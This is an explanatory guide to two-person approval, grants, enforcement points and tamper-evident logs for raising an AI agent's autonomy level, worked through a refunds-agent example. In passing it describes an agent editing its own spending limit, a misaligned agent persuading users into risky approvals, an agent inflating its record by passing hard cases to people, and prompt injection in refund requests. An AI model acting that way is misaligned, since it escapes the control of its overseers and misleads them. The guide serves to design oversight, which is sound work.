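# Raising an AI agent's autonomy level: two-party authorisation and tamper-evident logs

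## What a level change is and why two people approve it

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as looking up an order, editing a file or sending a payment. Organisations usually control what an agent may do by assigning it an autonomy level, a named setting that determines which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval first and which it may not take at all. They change the level as they gain or lose confidence in the agent. A raise is any change that lets an agent do more, or act with less human approval, whether or not anyone calls it a level change.

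Raising an agent's autonomy level requires two-party authorisation and an accountability log. Under two-party authorisation, a raise takes effect only after two different authorised people have approved the same request. The log records who changed an agent's level, when, on what evidence and with whose authorisation. It needs to be tamper-evident, meaning that anyone who checks it can detect later changes to an entry, though tamper evidence does not prevent them.

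### Level and capability

An autonomy level is a decision about how much of an agent's capability to allow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each defined by the role the user keeps. An operator plans and directs while the agent helps on demand. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. An approver steps in only to clear blockers or sign off consequential actions. An observer can watch and press an emergency off-switch. The same agent, with the same model and tools, could run at any of the five levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, has since adopted the scale.

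*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, rates an AI system's capability separately from its allowed autonomy. Capability, rated from C1 to C5, sets an upper bound on autonomy, rated from A1 to A5. The company chooses the autonomy level by weighing risk, reversibility and who will answer for failures. One of its systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It rates C4 and could technically run at A4, where nobody supervises individual steps, but the company holds it at A3 because an unsupervised repair can corrupt the data pipelines downstream. Another system, which helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year, rates C3 and runs at A2, where it only advises. The company can move the sensor-data system between A2 and A3 as its rollback tools mature, without reassessing the system's capability.

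### The refunds agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles customer refunds. The deployer is the head of customer operations, who put the agent into service and answers for that decision. (The EU AI Act uses "deployer" for the organisation itself.) The supervisor is the refunds team lead, who oversees the agent's daily work, can correct or stop it, and reports to the head of customer operations. The agent has three possible autonomy levels.

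| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes a refund | Decides, and issues the refund |
| 2 | Proposes a refund, and issues it after approval | Approves each refund |
| 3 | Issues refunds alone, up to $200 each and $5,000 a day | Approves any refund beyond either limit |

The agent now runs at Level 2, and the request is to move it to Level 3. If both people agree, the agent can issue as many as 25 refunds of $200, or 250 of $20, each day without prior review. That is up to $150,000 over a thirty-day month.

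A level also differs from a permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a permission as the policy unit for one specific operation or access. The glossary in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it in much the same way, with reading and writing as examples. The refunds agent needs the same permission at Level 2 and Level 3, since at both it has to call the payment system's refund function. Only the condition on using that permission changes. A list of the agent's permissions may therefore look the same whether or not the agent has to wait for approval. The condition belongs in the grant, which is the signed record of what an agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when.

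The published scales are not much better at capturing this change. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the refunds team is an approver at Level 2 and arguably still one at Level 3, because the larger refonds still need its sign-off. ExxonMobil's A3 covers actions that a person approves as well as unapproved actions with some means of limiting the damage, and the two dollar limits could count as such a means. A company that recorded only changes of level on either scale might therefore have no entry for the day its agent began to spend money without approval, so the definition of a raise has to be based on actions and approvals rather than labels.

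Human approval is an imperfect check. In the corpus behind *Soei* (2026), a system for keeping evidence of what coding agents do, every episode had a person at the end, yet about one in four of the episodes that changed code still ended unverified. Raising the agent to Level 3 removes even that check for most refunds, which is why the decision needs care.

### Four routes to an unauthorised escalation

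An unauthorised escalation is a raise that lacks the required authorisations, whoever or whatever caused it.

In the simplest case, one person changes the level alone. The team lead, with forty refunds waiting on a Friday afternoon, might switch the agent to Level 3, or the head of customer operations might do so to meet a cost target. Neither has to intend harm. Feng and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a misaligned agent (one whose objective conflicts with its user's) gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The user then makes the change because the agent persuaded them to.

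An agent may also change its own settings. Some systems are now designed to modify themselves. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, cites Continual Harness, which lets an agent refine its own prompt, skills, memory and subordinate agents while it runs. In the scale that *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) sets out for network operations, the top level allows an agent to refine its own operating procedures. Much self-modification does not raise an agent's autonomy level, since a better-worded prompt can leave its limits unchanged. The danger arises when the agent can edit those limits. If the refunds agent is instructed to clear the queue and can write to the file that holds the $200 limit, it could change that figure as a step in the task. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework that sets autonomy skill by skill,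 rules this out: "The agent cannot promote itself."

The vendor of the refund software can also change the level by shipping an update that lets small refunds through without approval unless the customer turns the old behaviour back on. In that case, nobody at the company has decided on the change, or perhaps even read the release notes. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar problem in which a tool begins to forward data to an outside service while its name and accepted inputs stay the same. They argue that the organisation must then reassess whether the existing grant covers the new behaviour.

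Finally, an agent's reach can grow while its level stays the same. For this reason, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses one scale for how people and the agent divide control and another, called agency, for operational reach. Suppose the company connects the refunds agent to a tool that gives customers store credit, and nobody adds store credit to the list of actions that need approval. The dashboard still shows Level 2, but the agent can now give out credit on its own. Feng and colleagues anticipate this problem in their proposal for autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would set the highest level at which an agent may run. Each certificate would apply to one technical specification and one environment, and a new tool that can manipulate a database could invalidate it.

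An approval can lose its basis without the agent's level being raised. Shajari gives the hypothetical example of a trading agent that an organisation approved on assumptions about market volatility and liquidity, which a severe disruption then breaks. The model, tools and credentials are unchanged, and the agent is permitted to do no more than before, so this does not count as a raise. The remedy is to lower the level, but a rule about who must approve raises will not prompt anyone to do that.

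### Where the two controls come from

The best-known use of the rule that no one person should be able to do certain things alone is in the handling of nuclear weapons. In October 1958 Fred Iklé, then at the research organisation RAND, wrote *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a memorandum that The President and the Bomb calls a key document in the history of nuclear safety. Iklé later recalled, in a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces in *Nuclear Explosion*, that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon, and that his study recommended always having two people in charge of critical controls and putting coded locks on the weapons. The locks were needed because they would hold even if somebody ignored the two-person rule.

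The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* still defines the aim as ensuring that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the Air Force's stated goal, which covers incorrect acts as well as unauthorised ones, so the second person must catch mistakes as well as treachery. In the Titan II missile silos, the two launch keys had to turn together, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. Air Force policy also requires each person to know the task well enough to detect a wrong step by the other. A second person who cannot tell a good request from a bad one adds little protection.

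Launch crews, however, verify that an order is authentic and carry it out, and the American president can give that order alone. The two people who approve a raise in an agent's autonomy level make the decision themselves. Their role is closer to the banking practice called maker-checker, in which one employee enters a transaction and another must confirm it before it goes through.

Computer security adopted the same idea as "separation of privilege". Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. They argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat it. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson built a model of commercial data integrity around separation of duty,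 the principle that different people should perform the different parts of a sensitive operation. Their model also required an append-only log with enough detail to reconstruct each operation.

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that a reliable record of a break-in could replace machinery to prevent one. A padlock on a flimsy cabinet works this way, since a thief has to damage the cabinet and the owner will notice. In a computer, they observed, a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it. Tamper-evident logs answer that objection, at least for entries already written.

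### Why the deployer and the supervisor

No published standard prescribes this exact pair. The nearest published schemes attach other conditions to a raise. *The Digital Apprentice* requires both evidence of competence at the relevant skill and a recorded human authorisation. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI systems, recommends a minimum number of work cycles at each tier, from three at the lowest to eight before the highest, with an error rate below a threshold and no critical errors. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* relies on sustained performance on measures such as how often people override the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes something close to an accountability log, a "transfer-of-control record" that documents every decision to let the system act, require approval or hand control back to a person.

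The choice of deployer and supervisor as approvers is therefore a design decision that has to be justified on its merits. Its main merit is that the two know different things. The team lead sees which refunds the agent gets wrong, and the head of customer operations knows what losses the company can bear and will have to explain them. Its weaknesses are that one approver reports to the other and that both stand to gain from raising the agent's level, which spares the team hours of approvals and saves the department money.

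Two-person approval should be required only for raising an agent's level. Under *HAIF*, any team member can trigger a move down without formal approval, and in *The Digital Apprentice* the system automatically rolls a skill back when quality drops. Lowering a level needlessly wastes some staff time, but letting an agent keep sending out wrong refunds until a second person signs off does much more harm.

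### What each control can do

Two-party authorisation can prevent a raise only if there is an enforcement point, a component outside the agent that checks each action against the current grant and blocks what the grant does not cover. Without one, a single person could raise the level by editing a settings page, even if the approval form requires two signatures. The enforcement point stops the team lead's Friday switch from having any effect, because the grant still requires approval for each refund. The supplier's new default and the store-credit tool are harder cases because nobody submits a request that the approvers could refuse. Only the enforcement point can block these changes, and only if the new behaviour has to pass through it. The agent's own edits also fail, provided that the agent cannot change the grant or the enforcement point.

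A log can reveal a raise in autonomy level, including one that authorisation failed to stop because both approvers were careless or colluding. It can't directly prevent a raise, though people who know of it may behave better. Zheng and colleagues list unalterable audit traces among the safeguards "preventing unsanctioned escalation to A4", but only the other safeguards on their list, such as programmed limits on how often the agent can loop, can do so directly. A log reveals a raise only if the change left an entry and somebody reads it. If the Friday switch did take effect and nobody read the log until the following Friday, up to $35,000 in refunds could already have gone out without approval.

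## Preparing a request: what counts as a raise and what evidence supports it

The two approvers need to see which settings would change and by how much, and they need some reason to believe the agent will handle the new settings well. A request to "move the refunds agent to Level 3" is therefore not enough on its own.

### From a level to a list of settings

Turning a level into a list means writing out every condition in a form that software can test, because an enforcement point cannot check a payment against the words "Level 3". The conditions for a refund are, for example, that the refund function is among the agent's tools, the amount is $200 or less and the day's total is still within $5,000.

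Most of the list covers the agent's tools, its credentials (the keys and passwords that other systems accept from it), its spending limits, the rules on which actions need a person's approval, and its right to delegate (to start other agents or pass work to them). The refunds agent's list needs a few more entries, because that agent would also gain freedom if unanswered requests went through by default, if refunds could go to a new bank account, or if somebody gave it write access to its own settings.

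| Setting | Level 2 | Level 3 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Order lookup, refund function, customer email | Same | Same |
| Credentials | One payment key, valid only for refunds | Same | Same |
| Where money can go | The card or account that paid for the order | Same | Same |
| Refunds without approval | None | Up to $200 each and $5,000 a day | Up to $300 each and $7,500 a day |
| Refunds with approval | All | Any beyond either limit | Any beyond either limit |
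| If nobody answers a request | The refund waits | Same | Same |
| Delegation | None | None | None |
| Changes to its own settings | None | None | None |
| Time before the level lapses | 12 months | 90 days | 12 months |

The ceiling is the most the company will let the agent do under this grant, and only a new grant can change it. Here it caps unreviewed refunds at $225,000 in a thirty-day month, compared with $150,000 at Level 3.

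A change is a raise if it widens any line of the list. Zhang and Zhang (2026) give a formal version of this comparison in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, a paper on agents that keep changing after deployment. One set of settings is no larger than another only if it is no larger on all five counts: the goal, the phase of the task, the resources the agent can touch, the types of effect it can have and the number of protected actions it may take. If a change widens one count and narrows another, neither set contains the other, and Zhang and Zhang put the same conditions on the change as on a plain expansion. The move from Level 2 to Level 3 is a raise because it adds $5,000 a day of unapproved spending, even though it sensibly cuts the time before the level lapses from twelve months to ninety days.

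An entry that says only "payment key" is useless if the same key also works for paying suppliers, so the list has to state what the key can do. A $200 refund limit means little if the agent can settle a $600 claim in three parts, so the company has to add together refunds on the same order.

### Raises that leave the named level alone

The best published figures on how far an agent's real freedom can drift from its named level come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It has six permission modes, which work much like autonomy levels. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or access the network. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. In bypass mode, the agent does almost everything without asking.

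Developers can also write rules that let particular commands run without a prompt, and they can add one with a keystroke. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that the prompt for a shell command offers "Yes, and don't ask again" next to a plain yes. Choosing it usually saves a rule that applies to every later session anywhere in the same repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The session stays in Manual mode throughout.

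Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, a share that was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. A company that logged only the mode would have a record of the bypass sessions but not of the rules.

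Some rules are harmless, such as the example in Anthropic's documentation, which lets the agent run a project's test suite. Others remove the limit almost entirely. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for running programs in languages such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, since a Python program can do nearly anything its user can. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect approved everything in advance.

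Switching an agent from auto mode to Manual can raise its autonomy, even though it looks like a reduction. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules because they would let commands skip the classifier, and the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If a developer has a rule that allows Python, Python programs then run without review by a person or the classifier.

Most of these people are developers making decisions about their own work, so the figures do not measure unauthorised escalation. They still show what people tend to do when an agent asks often and the prompt lets them turn the questions off. The refunds team lead is in the same position. If the refund software had a button for "don't ask again for this customer", the agent could stay at Level 2 for a year while the list of customers whose refunds nobody reviews grew every week.

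### Raises made by the supplier

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August 2026 that Anthropic had raised the starting autonomy level that day by making auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Defaults that Team administrators had already set stayed in place, but individual users who had chosen another mode might see a one-time prompt inviting them to switch.

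Anthropic at first kept the old default for customers on its Enterprise plan and for those who use Claude Code through its API or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, so that administrators had time to review the change. It planned to end this exception the following month and to notify Enterprise administrators beforehand.

Anthropic removed that exception in version 2.1.283, which made auto mode the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. That version came out between 18 September, the date Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* gives for version 2.1.277, and 28 September, by which time *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default. Enterprise customers on older versions keep the old default until they update, so for them a routine software update brings the raise. Administrators can still set a different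 default or turn auto mode off. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would make the same change and promised to email Enterprise administrators before the default changed for their organisations.

Anthropic made the change because people approve 97% of prompts, and in its own experiment the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Many users may well be safer in auto mode than they were before. The change is still a raise, because the agent acts with less human approval, and a company with a two-party rule would want its own deployer and supervisor to weigh Anthropic's evidence. An email to an administrator gives them that chance if the administrator forwards it.

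A smaller change came that summer in Claude Code version 2.1.198, released on 1 July. If a user didn't answer the agent's question within sixty seconds, it carried on using its own judgement. In *Claude Code*, Alders (2026) describes meeting this behaviour in his own work and then having Claude Code research how it had come about, so most of his timeline is the work of an AI system and deserves some caution. By that account, the release notes never mentioned the change, a user complained within hours, and Anthropic reversed the default on 3 July. The mode, tools and rules had stayed the same. The only change was to what the agent did when nobody answered, which few companies would have thought to write down.

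To keep its list accurate, a company therefore has to test the agent after each update rather than rely on release notes. For example, a tester can leave an approval request unanswered overnight, or ask for a refund of $201, and see what the agent does. The company can also hold the software at a known version until those tests are done, though this delays security fixes. Add-ons need the same treatment. Claude Code has a mode for locked-down scripts that refuses anything a person has not approved in advance, but according to Anthropic, an add-on the user has installed can still approve some of the calls this mode would otherwise refuse.

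### A rule for promotion

Once the request lists what would change, it has to give grounds for the change. The fullest published rule for this is in *The Digital Apprentice*, where Weber and Taneja set out when an agent may move up a tier in a particular skill. They divide the agent's outputs into consecutive windows that do not overlap. The correction rate of a window, written ρ(W), is the number of outputs that a person had to correct divided by the number of outputs in the window. An agent moves up only if all of these hold:

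- Its correction rate has fallen: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃), where Wₜ is the current window and Wₜ₋₃ the one three windows earlier.
- Its current correction rate is at or below a fixed threshold.
- If the organisation has a validated way to score quality automatically, a set proportion of outputs in the current window reach an acceptable score.
- A person has explicitly authorised the move, and the system has recorded it.

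The first step, from watching people work to drafting outputs in isolation, needs only the human authorisation. After a demotion, the agent must meet the full rule again, with a new authorisation.

Weber and Taneja compare windows three apart so that ordinary variation is not mistaken for improvement. They give no threshold values, so the organisation has to choose them. They also did not test the rule. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, with one language model producing answers and another grading them. Structured onboarding raised the average quality score from 0.717 to 0.957. After a shift in topic lowered the score to 0.930, changing the generation method brought it back up to 0.957. No agent moved up a tier, and Weber and Taneja report no human correction rates. It is still unknown whether agents that pass the rule do well at the higher tier.

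An agent that has been excellent from the start can fail this test, because its current correction rate must be strictly lower than its rate three windows earlier. An agent with two corrections in every window fails, and so does one that had none three windows ago, since its rate cannot go any lower. A company would do better to require a falling rate only while the rate is above the threshold.

### The refunds agent's record

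Suppose the company checks four consecutive windows of 200 refunds, all of $200 or less because those are the refunds that would no longer have a reviewer. At forty refunds a day, this takes twenty days. The team corrects 18 refunds in the first window, then 14, 9 and 5, or 9%, 7%, 4.5% and 2.5%. The latest rate is lower than the rate three windows earlier and below the company's 3% threshold, so the agent passes both correction tests.

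Five corrections in 200 is weak evidence, though. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 5.7%, so the figures are consistent with a correction rate nearly twice the threshold. An agent whose underlying correction rate had been 4% all along would pass both tests by luck in about one window in four, and it would get another chance every 200 refunds. To bring the upper end below 3%, the company would need to see no more than one correction in the 200, or the same 2.5% rate over about 4,500 refunds, which would take nearly four months. It may reasonably decide not to wait that long, in which case a lower limit, say $50 a refund, would suit the evidence better than $200.

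The second problem, which a larger sample doesn't fix, is that a correction rate reflects the reviewer as well as the agent. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that few corrections may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped looking carefully. They propose monitoring the reviewer with periodic seeded checks.

In a seeded check, somebody other than the reviewer adds known errors to the queue and counts how many the reviewer catches. For refunds, these might be a payment larger than the order or a refund for goods the customer never returned. The errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, the reviewer must not be able to recognise them as tests, and the payment system has to block them if the reviewer approves them.

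Suppose the refunds reviewer catches 8 of 20 seeded errors, or 40%. If the reviewer catches the agent's real errors at the same rate, and every correction was justified, the estimated true error rate is the correction rate divided by the catch rate, or 2.5% ÷ 0.4 = 6.25%. At that rate, the agent made twelve or thirteen wrong refunds in the window, and the reviewer caught five. Twenty seeded errors is a small sample too, and the reviewer's real catch rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%. But even at 64%, the estimated error rate is 3.9%, still over the threshold.

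If the agent used its full Level 3 allowance, and wrong refunds were of typical size with none of the money owed, an error rate of 2.5% would cost $3,750 over thirty days and one of 6.25% would cost $9,375. Some of that loss already happens at Level 2, where the reviewer catches five wrong refunds in every 200 and misses seven or eight. This suggests that neither the agent nor the review is good enough yet, and a raise would not improve either of them. Removing the review would add only the five errors it now catches, but its weakness is a better reason to improve it than to drop it.

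Even a careful reviewer and a long record at Level 2 can't fully show how the agent will perform at Level 3, because the situation changes. Once customers learn that small refunds go out without review, some will ask for more of them, and the earlier windows contain no such requests. After the raise, people also review few of the smaller refunds and so correct few of them, which makes a low correction rate a poor argument for going on to $300. To know how the agent was doing, the company would have to keep reviewing a random sample with seeded errors in it.

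### Evidence that does not depend on a reviewer

*Soei* proposes gates for coding agents that depend instead on whether an independent check, such as running the changed program, took place after the agent's last edit. An agent may hand back work without approval at each step once every claim of completion either has such a check behind it or is flagged as lacking one, the share of unverified hand-backs is below a target, and no passwords or keys have leaked into stored records. At the next level, where agents build on one another's work, checks should back at least 95% of the tasks the agent marks as complete. To merge and deploy code unattended, an agent also needs signed records of where each piece of work came from and a log that allows an exact replay. An agent earns each level for one class of task at a time.

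Ordinary practice falls far short of those targets. In the 45 sessions behind the paper, only 136 of 322 completed tasks (42.2%) had a check between the edit and the claim. All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so other teams' figures may be quite different.

An automatic check has a great advantage over a reviewer because it does not get tired. However, the prototype detects only that a check ran, so it counts even a failed test as proof. Until that changes, nobody could safely use its gates to grant more autonomy. The measurements also depended on what counted as a check. As the first author refined the classification rules, the share of code-changing episodes that ended unverified fell from 42.1% to 25.1%, although what the agent had done was unchanged. Under a 30% limit, the agent would have failed with the first version of the rules and passed with the last. *Soei*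 also lists the evidence for each level without naming anyone who must authorise it, so a company would need to add the human decision that *The Digital Apprentice* requires.

The two approaches can be combined. For the refunds agent, the equivalent of a test run would be a program, outside the agent's control, that compares each proposed refund with the order, delivery and returns records. It could serve as the automatic quality score in the promotion rule. It would catch every refund larger than the purchase, but it could not verify that a customer's photograph of a broken lamp was genuine, so the company would still rely on people for that.

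### Why performance should never move the ceiling

The agent helped produce all the evidence described so far, which worries Zhang and Zhang. They argue that such evidence may be used to determine how much autonomy the agent has under its ceiling at a given time, but never to set the ceiling itself.

In Zhang and Zhang's mechanism, a grant fixes a set of permitted effects, B, as the ceiling, and the agent starts with some part of it. As evidence comes in, the system may propose a new set of active permissions, but the enforcement point allows only those that are also in B (Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B). Permissions can always be reduced, but expanding them requires the evidence specified in the grant. If B capped refunds without approval at $300 and a run of good windows led somebody to propose $1,000, the agent would get $300. They prove that the ceiling holds if the enforcement point checks every action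 and identifies its effects correctly, and the agent cannot tamper with it.

Their main reason for keeping B fixed is that tests, error rates and task histories often come from the session that would benefit from more authority. If this evidence could raise B, the agent would partly control its own privileges, even without any bad intent. The refunds agent, for example, writes the summary that the reviewer reads, and a more persuasive summary means fewer corrections. If it passes difficult claims to a person and keeps the easy ones, its record improves even though its judgement hasn't. An agent that learns from corrections may also learn which mistakes the reviewer tends to let through.

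The other reason is that a record of good work shows that the agent usually does the job properly, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will respond when a customer hides instructions to it in a refund request, particularly if no customer has tried this yet. This attack is called prompt injection. An agent that has handled a thousand refunds correctly can still fall for a single attack, and the ceiling determines how much that attack can cost.

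Earned autonomy is still better than the alternatives, and Zhang and Zhang do not object to an agent gaining authority gradually beneath a fixed limit. A company that grants full authority at the start has no evidence to support the decision. One that never raises a level keeps its staff approving routine actions until they stop reading them or find a way round the prompts, as many Claude Code users have. A record built on the company's own refunds, with its own customers and policies, is also far more relevant than a supplier's benchmark, and a gradual approach lets the company find problems while the sums are still small.

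The human authorisation in *The Digital Apprentice* also answers part of the objection. Zhang and Zhang accept that a fresh human signature, an independent evaluation or an outside attestation can justify a tighter security limit than B, because the agent cannot produce these itself. How much the signature adds depends on what the signer looked at. An approver who sees only the falling correction rate is relying on the agent's own evidence, whereas the results of the seeded checks provide evidence that the agent could not easily have influenced.

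Zhang and Zhang do not settle where to put the ceiling. A ceiling that is too high protects little, and one that is too low interrupts useful work. For an agent that spends money, a company can start from the loss it could bear and the time it would take to notice a problem. Suppose the refunds company could absorb a loss of $25,000, and its finance team compares refunds with returned goods every three days. An agent that went wrong just after one comparison could spend three days' allowance before the next, so the daily ceiling should be no more than about $8,300. The company rounds it down to $7,500. The agent's performance does not affect this calculation. If the finance team began checking every day, the company could justify a higher ceiling and would set it by issuing a new grant.

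Losses that can't be measured in money are harder to handle this way. A refunds agent with access to customers' addresses could expose them all in a minute, and no daily allowance would make that acceptable. Such actions should usually require approval every time, however good the agent's record.

### When the evidence goes out of date

The case for the refunds agent's level can weaken without any raise, as with the trading agent whose market changed. If the company moves the refunds agent to a new model, the settings list stays the same, but the four windows describe how the old model behaved.

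Zhang and Zhang sort such changes into six overlapping classes. The settings list will usually show two of them, new tools or credentials and new subordinate agents. It may not show a change of model, instructions or stored memory, or a move to a new phase of the task, such as from drafting a message to sending it. The fifth class is outside material, such as an email or a web page, that the agent stores and later treats as guidance. The sixth is changes to the safeguards themselves, including the approval rules and the log. Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant list the kinds of change after which it stays valid, and that any other kind suspend it. They have not measured how often this would interrupt harmless work, but it might be often, because suppliers ship updates every few days.

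The company might let the refunds agent keep its grant after a correction to the wording of its emails, but require new evidence after a change of model. To apply that distinction, it needs a record of which setup the evidence covers. The request for Level 3 should therefore name the model, the version of the instructions and the tools in use during the four windows, along with the dates, the reviewer and the results of the seeded checks.

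## Getting the deployer's and the supervisor's authorisation

The request for Level 3 now goes to two people, the head of customer operations as deployer and the refunds team lead as supervisor. They should refuse it on the evidence so far, because the reviewer missed too many errors. Suppose the company accepts this, gives the reviewer better information about each order, corrects the agent's instructions and collects four new windows of 200 refunds. The team corrects 6, 4, 3 and then 1 of the refunds in these windows, and the reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors. The agent's estimated error rate falls to about 0.6% in the last window, so the request is now worth considering.

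### From request to grant

The procedure has five steps.

1. A person files the request, with the settings that would change and the evidence for changing them.
2. The approval system writes the request out in a fixed form and computes a digest, which is a short fingerprint of the text. After that, nobody can edit the request. They can only withdraw it and file another.
3. Each approver reads the same text and either signs its digest or refuses.
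4. The system checks that both signatures are genuine and cover the same digest, that they come from two different people in the right roles, and that both arrived before the deadline.
5. The system issues the grant, with a start, an expiry and the limits stated in the request.

The digest comes from a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing "$200" to "$2000" gives a completely different one. The text's format has to be fixed because "200" and "200.00" are different texts to a computer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a study of approval steps in agent software, reports that with Microsoft's open-source toolkit for governing agents, three of five sample decimal numbers would give a different digest in a checking program written in another language. This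 mismatch can make the system reject a good approval but not accept a bad one. However, people whose valid signatures keep failing will look for a way round the check.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes signing with an ordinary passkey, the kind of key that many people already use to log in to websites without a password. The person's phone or laptop uses the key only after a fingerprint, face or PIN check. At a login, the device signs a one-time challenge from the website. Here the challenge is the digest of the grant, so approvers need no new equipment. Ganesan has not fully built the design, but Kodathala and colleagues built and tested a gateway that collects approvals in much the same way. The method's one weak point is that the device signs the digest without displaying the grant's text, so the page that shows the request should come from the approval system, never from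 the agent.

Both approvers would see a text like this one, in which the details are invented:

| Item | Request 31 |
|---|---|
| Change | Refunds agent, from Level 2 to Level 3 |
| Filed by | Operations analyst, staff number 0862, 23 November 2026, 09:10 |
| Refunds without approval | From none to $200 each and $5,000 a day |
| Refunds with approval | From all to any beyond either limit |
| Unchanged settings | Order lookup, refund function and customer email; one payment key, valid only for refunds; money goes only to the card or account that paid; unanswered requests wait; no delegation; no changes to its own settings |
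| Ceiling | $300 each and $7,500 a day, unchanged |
| Start and expiry | 1 December 2026, 09:00, to 1 March 2027, 09:00, then back to Level 2 |
| Evidence | 800 refunds of $200 or less, 2 to 21 November; 6, 4, 3 and 1 corrections per 200; reviewer 0733 caught 18 of 20 seeded errors |
| Setup tested | Model release 8, instructions version 14, the three tools above |
| Deadline for both signatures | 25 November 2026, 17:00 |

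The two signatures, with the long strings shortened, would look like this:

| | Supervisor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Refunds team lead, staff number 0518 | Head of customer operations, staff number 0107 |
| Decision | Approve | Approve |
| Digest | 7c1e…a904 | 7c1e…a904 |
| Statement | The record matches what I have seen. We can check one refund in five and stop the agent at weekends. | The company can bear a loss of $15,000 between finance checks. I answer for this decision. |
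| Time | 23 November, 14:32 | 24 November, 10:05 |
| Signature | 3045…b21f | 3046…09ce |

Each person uses their key to sign a short message containing the digest, the request number, the decision and the statement, so nobody can reuse the signature for another request.

If either signature is missing at 17:00 on 25 November, the request lapses and the agent stays at Level 2. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies the same principle to every action an agent takes, which goes ahead only if each relevant control explicitly approves it. A small open-source package listed on pkg.go.dev (2026), a directory of software written in Go, likewise requires a signed approval, with a single-use number and a period of validity, before an agent may "escalate autonomy". In July 2026 the directory showed no other package using this one.

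Treating silence as refusal means the refunds team has to approve refunds by hand for a few more days, but treating it as consent would make it easiest to raise the agent's level while the head is on holiday. The deadline also prevents anyone from completing a half-approved request months later, based on evidence about a model the company no longer uses.

### What each person answers for

The head of customer operations answers for risk, purpose and liability. The risk is the amount a fault could cost before anyone noticed it. At Level 3 this is $15,000 over the three days between finance checks, which the company can absorb. The head also has to explain the purpose of giving the agent this freedom. Getting customers their money the same day is a good reason, but "We are losing two reviewers in January" is a warning that soon nobody will be checking the agent. The head is liable to the board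 for explaining any losses, and so needs to know whether the company's insurance and its contract with the payment provider cover refunds that no person approved.

The team lead is accountable for the agent's observed performance. The team lead may know, for example, that half of the 14 corrections in 800 refunds involved gift cards and that gift-card sales triple in December, which makes the low correction rate less reassuring.

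The team lead also has to judge whether the team can keep overseeing the agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise well. They argue that organisations need to find out how many agents a person can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes. At forty refunds a day and five minutes a check, the refunds team needs forty minutes to review one in five and more than three hours to review them all. The team may no longer have those forty minutes if the team lead takes on two more agents. If the agent works weekends and the team does not, a fault that starts on Friday evening could cost $10,000 over the weekend, so the team lead should refuse authorisation unless somebody on call can stop the agent.

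With the questions divided this way, if the head considers only the risk and the team lead only the record, one person judges each question and the company gets no second opinion. Both people should therefore read the whole list of settings, and either should be free to refuse for any reason. The division only determines which questions each of them must consider personally.

It also protects the junior signer. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation includes someone in a process to take the blame but gives them no real control over it. A team lead who had to vouch for the company's insurance would be in that position.

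### Four published design rules

Two approvals offer little protection if they refer to different versions of a request. Suppose the team lead approves a limit of $200, the analyst changes it to $2,000, and the head approves the new version. A system that only counts approvals would find two, even though the team lead never approved $2,000. *Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity and payments company ChainIT, describes a design that prevents this. In its example, a batch of bank transfers needs two approvers, and no money can move until both approvals refer to the same digest. ChainIT says its record of who holds which authority is in production, but the workflow engine that would combine the approvals is still in development, and the paper reports no tests.

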